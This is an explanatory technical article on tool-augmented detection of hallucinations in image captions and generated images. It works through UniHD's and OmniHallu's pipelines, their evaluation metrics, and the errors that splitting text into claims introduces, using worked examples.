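# Using external tools to detect hallucinations in image descriptions and generated images

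## What counts as a hallucination in an image description or a generated image?

A multimodal model is a language model that takes in images as well as text, and some multimodal models also produce images. In image-to-text tasks, a model writes about an image, for instance by captioning a photograph or answering a question about it. In text-to-image tasks, a model generates an image from a written prompt. Both kinds of output sometimes contain hallucinations, meaning content that conflicts with the input (the image or the prompt) or with established fact.

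*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each kind of hallucination. In image description, a model describes a photograph of apples as peaches. In image generation, a model draws pears when prompted for peaches. Neither the description nor the generated picture looks wrong on its own, so a hallucination detector has to compare the text with the image to find the error.

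According to the same survey, "hallucination" in computer vision first described super-resolution, the sharpening of coarse pictures, where inventing plausible detail was the goal rather than a fault. Some work on image generation still uses the word for something other than a mismatch with a prompt. *RODS* (2025), a paper on diffusion models (the technique behind many image generators), applies it to visual artifacts such as extra fingers and distorted limbs, which are defects whatever the user asked for.

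### Conflict with the input and conflict with fact

An output can conflict with its input, as the peaches do, or with what people know about the world. The survey by Chen and colleagues calls the first a faithfulness hallucination and the second a factuality hallucination. *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms modality-conflicting and fact-conflicting for much the same categories. Its detector, UniHD, gathers evidence from external programs such as an object detector or a search engine, and a multimodal model then uses that evidence to judge the output.

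A factual hallucination is an error about the world that cannot be identified from the image or prompt alone. Researchers sort errors within the two families by what the mistaken content is about. The clock, computer mouse and landmark examples in this table come from the survey.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example in a description | Example in a generated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Which things are present, or how many | Two cups in the text, one in the photo | Four candles in the prompt, five in the image |
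| Attribute | Properties such as colour or shape | A blue coat in the text, a red one in the photo | An oval clock in the prompt, a triangular one in the image |
| Scene text | Lettering inside the picture | "OVEN" in the text, "OPEN" on the sign | "BIRTHDAY" in the prompt, "BIRTDAY" on the cake |
| Relation | How things stand to one another | "To the right of" for an object on the left | A mouse beside the book in the prompt, above it in the image |
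| Fact | The world beyond the picture | The Louvre under the name of the Egyptian pyramids | A mountain landscape where the prompt calls for the pyramids |

Papers define these types differently. The instructions for UniHD's judge put counts under object and position under attribute, so "the umbrella is to the right of the chair" is an attribute claim. They also have a separate class for scene text, where one wrong letter counts as a hallucination. *OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later detector that also covers video and audio, uses object, attribute, relation and event, which includes errors such as fabricated actions. It would put the umbrella claim under relation, and it has no class for scene text. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) has separate classes for miscounting, misread text, invention (the thing is absent) and mischaracterization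 (the thing is present but described wrongly). Scores for "attribute" errors in different papers therefore can't be compared without checking what each paper includes in that class.

### Pairs of image and text

One formulation nevertheless covers both directions. In the UniHD paper, Chen and colleagues write the thing to be checked as a pair,

a = {v, x},

where v is an image and x is a text. In image-to-text, v is the image that the model received and x is the text that it wrote. In text-to-image, x is the user's prompt and v is the image that the model drew. The text x holds claims c₁, …, cₙ, a claim being a single checkable statement. The detector must label each claim hallucinatory or non-hallucinatory and give a reason. Hallucination in text-only output is the special case in which v is empty.

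A segment is a sentence or part of a text that contains one or more claims. It counts as hallucinatory if any of its claims is hallucinatory, and a whole response counts as hallucinatory if any of its segments is. A caption with twenty claims is therefore labeled hallucinatory even if only one of them is, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts claims, segments or responses.

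The claims a detector checks come from the model's output in image-to-text, but from the user's prompt in text-to-image, since an image contains no sentences to split. This affects what can count as an error. A caption that leaves out the dog in the foreground makes no false claim, so a detector passes it. Mickus and colleagues adopt this as a principle, asking whether a text is true of the image and ignoring how much of the image it covers. A generated image that leaves out a requested dog, however, fails a claim in the prompt. An invented dog in a caption is an error, but an unrequested dog in a generated image usually contradicts nothing in the prompt, so a detector has no claim to label.

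Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, argue that this view is backwards for text-to-image generation. They reserve "hallucination" for what the generator adds beyond the prompt, such as oranges in "a bowl of apples" or a rider on "a horse", and they call missing or misdrawn content misalignment. Theirs is a position paper that offers a taxonomy but no measurements. Any picture of a doctor must show particular clothes and a particular face, so counting every attribute that the prompt does not imply as a hallucination would flag nearly every image. Their own examples rely on what a generator draws consistently across many images, which is a more workable test but cannot be applied to a single prompt and image. Still, a checker that takes its claims only from the prompt would miss the oranges.

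This gap exists even within a single paper. Yang and colleagues formally define an output as hallucinated if it contains any claim outside G, the set of elements derivable from the input. Taken literally, that covers the oranges, because nothing in "a bowl of apples" supports them. But their procedure splits the prompt into claims and verifies those against the image, so no step checks for oranges.

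### One true sentence, several verdicts

Definitions also differ on whether a correct fact counts as a hallucination if the image doesn't show it. For example, a model might caption a photograph of the Eiffel Tower and correctly add that the tower opened in 1889.

The 1889 claim should pass under UniHD, which counts conflict with world knowledge as hallucination and can check the date with a search engine. Under the annotation rules of Mickus and colleagues, it is a hallucination, because they treat factual claims that the image cannot verify as unsupported (an expression of uncertainty, such as "it looks like", is exempt). It is less clear how the claim fits OmniHallu, whose definition covers anything unsupported by the input, which seems to include the date, but none of whose four types is a factual class. In *HalDec-Bench*, a benchmark for detectors of caption errors, Saito, Shinoda and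 colleagues (2026) gave annotators a third label, "unknown", for sentences whose correctness they could not determine, such as those about smell or wind, and excluded these sentences from scoring. The 1889 claim might well be labelled "unknown" too.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) offers a good account of why definitions can disagree about whether the same output is a hallucination. It argues that every definition assumes a reference world that sets what is true, a view that sets which part of that world is relevant to the input, and a conflict policy that sets which source takes priority when sources disagree. In the paper's example, a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but when asked where he lives, it answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher may call this a hallucination because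 it contradicts the source, while a researcher who works on general question answering may call it correct. Under the paper's formal definition, an output counts as hallucinated if at least one of its claims is false under the chosen reference world and policy. Claims judged "unknown" do not count as hallucinations.

Under this scheme, the date in the Eiffel Tower case is true if the reference world includes encyclopedias, but unknown if it includes only the photograph. Mickus and colleagues treat such an unknown as a hallucination, while Liu and colleagues would not. Recent papers still differ on the definition. *HalluScope* (2026) counts inconsistency with the visual input, the textual context or world knowledge. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports this broad usage and a narrower one, limited to unfaithful descriptions of objects in the image,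 and tries to cover both. The definition matters for tools in particular because a search engine will not improve a detector's score on a benchmark without factual claims.

### Scoring a detector

Once people have labelled the claims, we can score a detector by comparing its labels with theirs. Here is an invented caption of a kitchen photograph, split into ten claims, each labelled H (hallucinatory) or N (non-hallucinatory).

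| Claim | Human label | Detector's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A woman stands at the stove | N | N |
| She wears a green apron | N | N |
| The wall clock is round | N | N |
| A cat sits on the floor | N | N |
| The kettle is steel | N | H |
| The window is open | N | H |
| Three pans hang on the wall | H | H |
| The calendar reads "June" | H | H |
| A dog lies by the door | H | H |
| The cup is left of the sink | H | N |

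Precision is the share of the detector's flags that are right. It flagged five claims as hallucinatory and three of them were, so precision is 3/5 = 0.60. Recall is the share of the real hallucinations that the detector flagged. It flagged three of the four, so recall is 3/4 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.667 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything.

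The same calculations apply to the non-hallucinatory class. The detector labeled five claims non-hallucinatory, four of them correctly, for a precision of 0.80. Six claims were actually non-hallucinatory, so recall is 4/6 = 0.667, and F1 is 0.727. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, (0.667 + 0.727)/2 = 0.697, which papers usually print as 69.7.

Accuracy, which is 7 out of 10 here, can be misleading when hallucinations are rare. Saito and colleagues found them in only 6.5% of the sentences that GPT-5 wrote about images. A detector that labeled all of those sentences as free of hallucinations would be 93.5% accurate without detecting any. Its macro-F1 would be only about 48%, because its F1 on the hallucinatory class would be zero.

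*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) points out that researchers use two formulas for macro F1. One averages the classes' F1 scores, as above. The other averages precision and recall over the classes first and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages, which gives 0.704 in the kitchen table example. The difference there is trivial, but the paper shows that it can reach 0.5 when a detector's errors are lopsided. The scores that UniHD and OmniHallu report match the first formula.

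Some detectors return a score instead of a yes or no. Saito and colleagues, for instance, prompt models to rate from 0 to 100 how well a sentence fits an image. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits such detectors. It is the probability that a detector scores a random correct statement above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 50%. The kitchen caption has six correct claims and four incorrect ones, which make 24 pairs of one correct and one incorrect claim. A detector that ranks 18 of those pairs correctly, with no ties, has an AUROC of 75%. AUROC is calculated without a cut-off between "fits" and "does not fit", so it does not show where to put the cut-off that anyone deploying a detector has to choose.

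All of these numbers take the human labels as given. Fleiss' kappa measures how far the annotators agree with one another beyond chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ),

where P is the observed share of agreeing pairs of annotators, averaged over items, and Pₑ is the agreement to expect if they assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. If 40% of all labels are H and 60% are N, then Pₑ = 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Observed agreement of 0.90 then gives κ = 0.38/0.48, or about 0.79. For MHaluBench, the test set that accompanies UniHD, Chen and colleagues report 0.822 among three annotators. For the image portion of their own benchmark Yang and colleagues report 0.89, before they discarded every sample on which annotators disagreed, about 24% of the initial pool across images, video and audio. Values above 0.80 conventionally count as near-perfect agreement, though no evidence stands behind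 that threshold. And kappa concerns agreement only. Three annotators who share a blind spot, or a questionable definition, will agree very well.

### Grading the checker and grading the generator

A hallucination benchmark evaluates generators. POPE, an early example described in the survey by Chen and colleagues, tests a model with yes-or-no questions about 500 photographs, such as "Is there a dog in the image?". The older CHAIR computes the share of objects mentioned in a model's captions that are missing from the images. A detector benchmark evaluates the checker instead. It uses a fixed set of outputs with human labels and measures how well a detector recovers those labels. *HalDec-Bench* reports both kinds of result for GPT-5. The 6.5% above is for captions GPT-5 wrote, and GPT-5 reached an average AUROC of 77.9% when it checked captions from eight models.

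The literature does not always distinguish benchmarks that test generators from benchmarks that test detectors. The UniHD paper lists POPE and AMBER as tests of generators, whereas the OmniHallu paper lists both under detection. The UniHD listing seems right for POPE, because POPE's questions go to the model whose hallucinations are being measured. In practice, the two kinds of benchmark also depend on each other. Scoring thousands of a generator's free-form captions requires an automatic detector, and every hallucination the detector misses makes the generator look better than it is.

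## How does a tool-augmented checker get from an output to a verdict?

Chen and colleagues presented UniHD in August 2024 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The detector takes an image and a text and works in four steps. A multimodal model splits the text into claims, then writes queries about each claim. Tools answer the queries, and the model uses the answers and the image to label each claim. Chen and colleagues built versions on GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision without any training, so UniHD's behavior depends on its prompts and tools. Parts of the code come from two earlier systems, FacTool, which checks facts in text, and Woodpecker, which corrects captions.

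### Extracting the claims

The first step turns the text into a numbered list of claims. In one of the paper's examples, a model has written two sentences about a photograph of a soccer match. UniHD turns them into four claims:

1. The right-hand athlete wears red.
2. The right-hand athlete plays for Club América.
3. Club América is an American team.
4. The scene has the excitement of a soccer match.

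The first two claims depend on what is in the photograph, while the third depends on facts outside it. The fourth is so vague that it is hard to say what would make it false.

Chen and colleagues skip this step in their experiments. They use the claims supplied with MHaluBench, which ChatGPT had already extracted, and need to extract claims themselves only for new material. Their scores therefore don't measure how well UniHD splits a text into claims.

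### Writing queries that select the tools

In the second step, the model answers four prompts, one for each kind of evidence. Every prompt contains the full list of claims, and for each claim the model must return either one or more queries or the word "none", which means the claim does not need that tool. Because the queries determine which tools run, UniHD has no separate component that sorts claims into types.

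| Evidence | What the model must write | Restrictions | An example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Names of the things in the claim, in the singular | No scenes, sky, ground, words, countries, names or places | A man next to a motorcycle: "man.motorcycle" |
| Attribute | Simple questions about colour, action or position | No counts, no questions about existence, no scene text, preferably one object per question | A man in a white apron: "What color is the apron?" |
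| Scene text | A question about lettering in the image | "None" for claims about objects, colours, actions or positions | A stop sign with an odd message: "What does the stop sign say in the image?" |
| Fact | Two "effective and skeptical" search queries | "None" if the claim does not rest on factual knowledge | Huawei is in Shenzhen: "Where is Huawei headquartered?" and "Huawei company" |

Many of the example questions leave out the answer the claim proposes. Searching "Where is Huawei headquartered?" can bring up a page that names another city, whereas searching "Huawei Shenzhen" would mostly bring up pages that contain both words. Some examples do include the proposed answer, such as "Is Club América an American soccer team?", one of the two searches for the third soccer claim.

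The fact prompt also separates claims that a picture can settle from those it can't. It assigns "none" to the claim that Huawei made the black phone in the image, since a search engine has no information about that particular phone. The scene-text prompt turns a similar claim about a Samsung device into a question about the brand, which lettering on the device might answer.

The attribute prompt takes the object names as an additional input, so the model has to write those names first, and anything it omits from them can also be missing from the attribute questions. For example, a claim that the sky is overcast yields no object name because the object prompt excludes sky. The attribute prompt also discourages questions that concern only a scene, so the claim will probably reach the judge without any evidence.

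Some of the examples contradict the rules above them. The attribute prompt prohibits questions about counts and existence, but its first example includes "Are there two cats on the right in the image?" Language models follow examples as well as instructions, so the model may well write such questions too. The prompt also excludes the uncertain parts of a claim, those with words like "maybe" or "likely", so a hedged caption will get fewer attribute questions than one that states the same thing with certainty.

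### Running the tools in parallel

The third step turns queries into evidence. Chen and colleagues chose these tools for the first version:

- Grounding DINO looks for objects. It is an open-set detector, meaning that it searches for whatever the query names instead of a fixed list of categories. For each object it finds, it returns the name and a bounding box, a rectangle around the object.
- MAERec reads scene text and returns each word with its own box.
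- Serper, a service that gives programs access to Google Search, returns snippets from the top results.
- The judge itself, GPT-4V or Gemini, answers the attribute questions.

A box consists of four numbers, [x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂], which give the top-left and bottom-right corners as fractions of the image's width and height. An x of 0.5 is halfway across, and y increases downward.

The team's code page, *An Easy-to-Use Multimodal Hallucination Detection Framework for MLLMs* (2023), gives the default settings. Grounding DINO has a confidence threshold of 0.35 for boxes, so a missing box means only that no candidate scored high enough, and the object may still be present. An area threshold of 0.001 apparently discards boxes that cover less than a thousandth of the image. For scene text, DBNet++ locates the lettering and MAERec reads it. The number of search snippets is set to ten. The language model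 runs at a temperature of 0.2, which makes its answers vary little from run to run, and each reply is limited to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words).

This is what the tools return for the soccer photograph:

| Claim | Queries | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The right-hand athlete wears red | "athlete", "uniform", and a question about the uniform's colour | Boxes for two athletes and two uniforms; the answer "white" |
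| The right-hand athlete plays for Club América | "athlete", and a question about the writing on the uniform | Boxes for two athletes; the words "DALLAS" and "Panasonic" |
| Club América is an American team | Two web searches | A professional football club based in Mexico City |
| The scene has the excitement of a match | None | None |

UniHD uses the question about the writing on the uniform only to decide whether to run MAERec. If at least one claim has a scene-text question, MAERec reads the lettering in the image, whatever the question is about. That is why "Panasonic" appears in the evidence although nobody asked about it.

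In the last step, the judge has to use the boxes to work out whose uniform has "DALLAS" on it. The word spans 0.447 to 0.533 horizontally and 0.525 to 0.661 vertically. It lies entirely inside the box for the uniform on the right, which spans 0.304 to 0.888 and 0.333 to 0.809. The uniform on the left ends at 0.355 horizontally, well to the left of the word. No tool makes this comparison, since the tools run at the same time and none uses another's results.

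The evidence lists in the paper contain names, words and coordinates but no confidence scores, so a judge can't distinguish a box that barely passed the threshold from one that the detector scored near 1.

### The judge as its own attribute tool

The attribute "tool" adds no outside evidence, because GPT-4V answers the question about the uniform's colour and later uses its own answer, "white", as evidence on whether the uniform is red. Chen and colleagues describe this as similar to self-reflection, in which a model reviews its own output.

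The extra step could still help, because the question about the uniform doesn't mention red and the model has to name a colour without that suggestion. A short question about one object may also make the model attend more closely to that object than one entry in a list of claims would. But both answers come from the same model and the same image. If GPT-4V mistakes white for red in the shadow of a stadium roof, it will probably do so twice, and the first answer will appear to confirm the second.

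The verdict prompt makes this worse by presenting the answers as the result of an "attribute detection expert model", in the same format as the boxes from Grounding DINO. The label doesn't indicate that this expert is the same model that is now giving the verdict. A more cautious design would label the answers as the model's own earlier opinion, or get them from a different model.

### Giving a verdict with reasons

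In the fourth step, the judge receives the image, the list of claims and the evidence grouped by tool. The prompt also contains worked examples and definitions of the four kinds of error. The judge must return a label and a reason for each claim, in order.

Under the central rule, a claim is a hallucination if it conflicts with the visual information in the image, and a non-hallucination otherwise. There is no third label, so a claim that nobody can check should pass. However, the body of the paper describes the criterion as the "level of evidence support" for a claim. By that criterion, a claim without evidence might fail, which matters in the Volkswagen example below.

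For the soccer photograph, the judge labels the first three claims hallucinatory and the fourth non-hallucinatory. The fourth claim had no query and no evidence, so the judge labeled it from the image alone, as the paper's baseline, self-check, does for every claim. UniHD therefore mixes tool-based checking with self-check, in proportions that depend on how often the query prompts produce "none".

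The judge's reasons can misstate where its evidence came from. Its explanation of the first verdict reads as if the object detector, Grounding DINO, had identified one athlete in white and another in red, but the detector returned only names and boxes. "White" came from the judge's own answer to the attribute question. The evidence doesn't include the left-hand athlete's colour, so the judge must have taken that from the image. The verdict is right, but a user who reads the reason would credit a specialised tool with an observation that GPT-4V made.

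### The beach example

The verdict prompt for image-to-text includes a worked example about a beach photograph to show the judge how to reason from the detector's boxes. In the example, the detector has found four people, two chairs and an umbrella, and the attribute, scene-text and search entries are empty. The judge has three claims to assess.

The first claim is that five people are swimming. The detector returned four boxes for people, and that count alone makes the claim false, so the model answer is "hallucination". The answer also includes the remark that the people "might be swimming", which no tool has checked.

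This reasoning works only if the detector found everyone. The people in the photograph are small, and the smallest box covers 0.0014 of the image (0.029 wide by 0.049 high), not far above the default area threshold of 0.001. A fifth swimmer slightly farther out could fall below the threshold, and a correct caption would then get the label "hallucination". The judge also receives the image, so it could in principle detect the missing swimmer, but its verdict would have to contradict the detector's output.

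The second claim lists a chair, an umbrella and a surfboard. The detector returned no box for a surfboard, and the answer labels the claim a hallucination, citing both the detector and the judge's own inspection of the image. One missing item is enough to fail the whole claim, even though the umbrella is there. The answer also notes that the image has two chairs where the claim has "a chair", but it is unclear whether that alone would count as an error.

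The third claim places a green umbrella to the right of the chair. The prompt encourages the judge to use the boxes to determine positions but gives no formula. A natural choice is to compare the boxes' horizontal centres, (x₁ + x₂)/2.

| Object | Left edge | Right edge | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chair | 0.398 | 0.637 | 0.5175 |
| Second chair | 0.621 | 0.789 | 0.7050 |
| Umbrella | 0.501 | 0.968 | 0.7345 |

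The umbrella's centre, at about 0.73, is clearly to the right of the first chair's, at about 0.52. The second chair's centre, at about 0.71, is only 0.03 to the left of the umbrella's, or 30 pixels in a photograph 1,000 pixels wide. If the detector had put the umbrella's right edge at 0.909 instead of 0.968, its centre would coincide with the second chair's.

The edges are inconclusive too. The umbrella's box extends past the second chair on both the left and the right, and it covers most of the chair's height. Someone looking at the photograph might well say the umbrella stands over the second chair, or behind it.

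The model answer is nevertheless "non-hallucination". Its stated reason is that the umbrella is to the right of "the chairs", plural. The boxes support this for the first chair, but for the second it depends on how the boxes are compared, which the prompt doesn't specify. It is also unclear which chair the claim refers to, so the boxes alone can't settle it. They don't show colour either, and the attribute entry is empty, so the judge has to check "green" against the image.

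### The same steps for a generated image

In one of the paper's text-to-image examples, the user asks for a car with a Volkswagen logo and the words "Travel Around the World" on its side, and a man in glasses and a dark coat standing beside it. UniHD extracts claims from the prompt and checks the generated image against them.

| Claim from the prompt | Queries | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
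| The logo is on the side of the car | "car", and two searches about the Volkswagen logo | A car; a description of the logo as a V and a W | Hallucination |
| The side reads "Travel Around the World" | "car", and a question about the lettering | A car; "TRAVEL", "WORRLD", "AROUND", "YOURD", "THE" | Hallucination |
| A man stands beside the car | "man", "car", and a question about the man | A man and a car; the answer that a man stands beside the car | Non-hallucination |
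| The man wears glasses and a dark coat | "man", "glasses", "coat", and a question about the coat's colour | A man and a coat, but no glasses; the answer "dark gray" | Hallucination |

The tools work best on the lettering. MAERec returned the words out of order, but the positions of their boxes show the correct order. The vertical centres are about 0.37 for "TRAVEL", 0.43 for "AROUND", 0.65 for "YOURD", 0.71 for "THE" and 0.77 for "WORRLD". From top to bottom, the side of the car reads "TRAVEL AROUND YOURD THE WORRLD", and the judge reads it the same way. The claim fails because the prompt's rule allows no wrong letters.

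However, the judge's reason is partly wrong. It treats "YOURD" as a misspelling of "YOUR", but the user never asked for "your", so the word should not be on the car at all.

The verdict on the logo is harder to defend. The judge's stated reason is that there is not enough detail to confirm that the logo is Volkswagen's, but the prompt requires a conflict to fail a claim. Under that rule, the claim should have passed unless the picture showed a different logo. The tools could not have settled this, because none of them examined the logo in the picture. The search returned a written description of the logo, and the object query was only for a car.

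The judge may have applied the same looser standard to the glasses. It began its written reason by stating that there is no information about them. Grounding DINO searched for glasses and returned no box, which is some evidence that they are missing, though a detector can overlook objects that small. The only attribute question for this claim was about the coat, not the glasses.

UniHD needs few changes to check text-to-image output. The verdict prompts for the two directions have the same four rules but differ in where the claims come from and in their worked examples. In one text-to-image example, a car is supposed to have "Hello World" written on it. The text reader finds only "worlld", but the sample answer quotes the lettering as "hello worlld", so the judge can evidently fill gaps in the evidence by reading the image itself.

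### Judging all claims in one batch

UniHD's judge receives all the claims for an image-text pair together and returns all the verdicts in one reply. Chen and colleagues cite efficiency and context as the reasons. A caption with ten claims takes one call instead of ten, and the image and the evidence go into the prompt only once. The claims can also clarify one another. For example, "The man wears glasses and a dark coat" would be ambiguous by itself in a street full of people, but the other claims show that it refers to the man beside the Volkswagen.

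The drawback of judging the claims together is that the verdicts are no longer independent. If the judge confuses the two athletes when it checks the uniform, it will probably confuse them again when it checks the team. The claims may also mislead the judge because together they amount to the description it is supposed to check. Five swimmers, an umbrella and a surfboard make a plausible beach scene, so a judge that reads these claims together may accept the surfboard more readily.

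Matching evidence to claims is another possible source of error. The prompts group evidence by tool, not by claim, so the judge has to work out which box or snippet belongs to which claim. This is easy with three claims and seven boxes but harder as the lists grow. The default limit of 1,024 tokens also leaves room for only about twenty claims, if a verdict and its reason take about 50 tokens. A reply that breaks off or departs from the required format can spoil the verdicts for the whole caption.

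Batching also affects how much a test set can show. When errors cluster within captions, a hundred claims from ten captions provide less information about a detector's accuracy than a hundred claims from a hundred captions. Measuring these effects would require running the same claims both in batches and one at a time.

### How OmniHallu changes the design

Chen and colleagues call UniHD tool-agnostic, meaning others can replace its tools, and later systems have done so. *UHDF* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the closed models with open-source ones and separated the sources of evidence so that the pipeline itself would introduce fewer errors. OmniHallu (Yang and colleagues) keeps the general sequence of splitting, checking and judging but gathers much of its evidence differently.

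| Task | UniHD | OmniHallu, for images |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the text | GPT-4V or Gemini | GPT-4.1 |
| Objects | Grounding DINO | Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro |
| Colours and actions | The judge's own answers | Votes of three models |
| Positions | Boxes and the judge's own answers | Votes of three models |
| Scene text | MAERec | No dedicated tool |
| Facts | Web search through Serper | No dedicated tool |
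| Verdict | The model that wrote the queries | GPT-5.2 |

GPT-4.1 first splits the text into atomic claims, which should each be self-contained and verifiable. Claims about objects go to a newer version of Grounding DINO. Claims about attributes, relations and events go to three multimodal models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, InternVL2.5-78B and GPT-4.1, which independently check each claim against the image. The description of the architecture omits how the system decides a claim's type, a step that UniHD handles explicitly in its query prompts.

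The three models vote with equal weight because Yang and colleagues consider them comparable in performance and had no reliable way to compare one model's confidence with another's. GPT-5.2 then receives the vote summary and each model's judgment, evidence and confidence, and it returns the final label with a reason. It doesn't have to follow the majority, so it can in principle accept one model's judgment over the other two if that model reports a more convincing observation. Oddly, GPT-5.2 receives the same confidence signals that Yang and colleagues found too hard to compare across models when they set the weights.

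Voting addresses the weakness of UniHD's attribute tool, since GPT-5.2 no longer has only its own opinion to consult. How much it helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of the three gets 20% of claims wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or when all three do, which has a probability of

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104,

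or about 10%. If they always err on the same claims, the majority is wrong 20% of the time and the vote achieves nothing. Real models fall somewhere in between, as they learn from overlapping data and have trouble with the same small or half-hidden objects. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a majority vote can't correct an error that all the experts share.

In the beach example, OmniHallu would probably split "five people swimming" into a claim about the number of people, which the detector would check, and a claim about what they are doing, which would go to a vote. Three models would also use the photograph to vote on whether the umbrella is to the right of the chair. The verdict would then not depend on 0.03 of the image's width, but readers would lose a measurement they could check by hand.

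OmniHallu relies on external tools less than UniHD does. For images, its only specialised program is an object detector, and the rest of its evidence comes from multimodal models' judgments. It doesn't use a separate text reader to check a misspelled sign or a web search to check a wrong date. Yang and colleagues also trained a small verifier that can settle the easier claims before the more compute-intensive models run.

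## Why are outputs broken into claims, and what errors does that add?

A caption usually mixes true and false statements, so one verdict on the whole caption doesn't show which part is wrong. Splitting it into claims also lets tools check specific details, such as using an object detector to search for a surfboard. And a model that judges a long statement in one pass may accept it because parts of it are true. *CREDENCE* (2026), a paper on checking written claims against retrieved documents, explains that strong evidence for two of three assertions can outweigh the contradiction of the third. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same pattern in its error analysis, where unsplit statements were accepted on partial evidence.

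Splitting fixes this if the checker fails the whole claim when any part is false, but not if it follows the majority, because the two true parts outnumber the false third assertion. *CREDENCE* describes its rule both ways in different places. UniHD and OmniHallu's benchmarks fail a response on one false claim, which avoids the problem but makes false alarms much more common.

### What makes a good claim

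OmniHallu's claims are supposed to be atomic, self-contained and verifiable. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) sets out fuller requirements for its own method, which checks a generated image by turning the prompt into questions that a visual question-answering model answers from the image. It defines an atomic proposition as one that can be verified as true or false against the image and can't be divided into smaller propositions with truth values of their own. "Is there a blue motorcycle?" isn't atomic, because "no" could mean that the motorcycle is missing or that it is red. The questions must also cover everything in the prompt and nothing else, contain no duplicates, and respect the dependencies between questions.

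A language model first turns the prompt into short tuples, such as (motorcycle) for an object, (blue, motorcycle) for an attribute and (next to, motorcycle, doors) for a relation. It then rewrites each tuple as a yes-or-no question, and finally lists which tuples depend on which. Experts judged 96.5% of the questions for 30 prompts to be atomic and 97.5% to be unique, compared with 78.5% and 65.4% for TIFA, an earlier method of the same kind.

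It is hard to make claims both atomic and self-contained. For example, the caption "A man in a red hat is holding a dog" can be split into "A man is wearing a red hat" and "A man is holding a dog". If the photograph shows two men, one with the hat and the other with the dog, both claims are true, but the caption is false because it requires one man to have both. Rewriting the second claim as "The man in the red hat is holding a dog" makes it clear that both claims are about the same man, but the second claim is no longer atomic. If it is false, the error could be about the hat or the dog.

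*The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes this as a conflict between isolating facts and restoring their context, and proposes splitting the claim but scoring the evidence against the full original. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covers for when splitting a claim into atoms preserves its truth. It also notes that a logically sound claim can mislead through what readers infer from it. A caption can therefore mislead even when every claim in it is true, and a checker that works claim by claim will pass it.

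### How splitting goes wrong

These invented examples show four common failures.

| Failure | Original text | Extracted claims | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost context | A man in a red hat is holding a dog | A man is wearing a red hat; a man is holding a dog | A false caption can pass |
| Changed meaning | The bag looks like leather | The bag is leather | The checker tests a stronger statement than the model made |
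| Omission | Two cups and a spoon are on the tray | Two cups are on the tray | Nothing checks the spoon |
| Duplicate | A motorcycle is parked outside | There is a motorcycle outside; the vehicle outside is a motorcycle | One mistake counts twice |

How often this happens depends on the text and the splitter. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual review of 120 split segments. Eleven had problems: five changed the meaning slightly, three were incompletely split, two contained an unresolved reference such as a pronoun, and one was uninformative. None left out or invented content. Correcting the splits by hand changed the affected segments' scores by only 0.07 on average, and the average across all 120 by 0.006.

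Even competent splitters disagree about how many claims a sentence contains. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more in 48 of them. There may be no correct number. For the prompt "A table topped with bags of luggage and purses", Cho and colleagues' annotators left the relation between purses and table implicit, while the generated questions included one about it. The choice affects hallucination rates, because the number of claims is the denominator. If one of a caption's four claims is false, the rate is 25%. If the splitter divides each of the three true claims in two, one claim in seven is false, and the rate falls to 14%.

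OmniHallu uses GPT-4.1 to split outputs into claims. Yang and colleagues compared these claims with ones written by people, using 300 samples across images, video and audio. For images, coverage was 0.96 and redundancy was 1.08. Coverage is presumably the share of human claims that GPT-4.1 reproduced, and a redundancy of 1.08 appears to mean about eight surplus claims per hundred. Audio was worse, with coverage of 0.89 and redundancy of 1.21.

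A coverage of 0.96 is good, but it leaves 4% of claims unchecked because the tools only examine claims that the splitter extracts. Captions in OmniHallu's benchmark have 4.2 claims on average, so at this rate the splitter would miss roughly one claim for every six captions.

UniHD's published scores don't account for claims lost during extraction, because Chen and colleagues tested it on ready-made claims. With GPT-4V, UniHD detected 85.3% of the hallucinatory claims in image-to-text. If it had to extract the claims itself and lost 4% of them at random, it would detect about 82% (0.96 × 85.3%). This estimate is rough because the 4% comes from a different splitter and dataset. The losses may also not be random, since vague statements seem the most likely to be missed.

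### Claims that depend on one another

Even good splitting can produce claims that make sense only if another claim is true. If there is no motorcycle, the question "Is the motorcycle blue?" has no sensible answer, but a question-answering model will often give one anyway. In one of Cho and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks for a car playing soccer. The model answers "no" when asked whether there is a car, but "yes" when asked whether the car is playing soccer.

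Cho and colleagues arrange the questions in a graph, with an arrow from each parent question to the questions that presuppose a "yes" to it. If the answer to the parent is "no", the system skips those questions and counts them as "no" too. The team compared this rule with two alternatives, using the question-answering model PaLI.

| Treatment of dependent questions | Agreement with people, per question | Correlation with people's overall ratings |
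|---|---|---|
| Ask every question regardless | 65.2% | 0.570 |
| Drop the children of a failed parent | 71.4% | 0.561 |
| Count the children as "no" | 73.8% | 0.571 |

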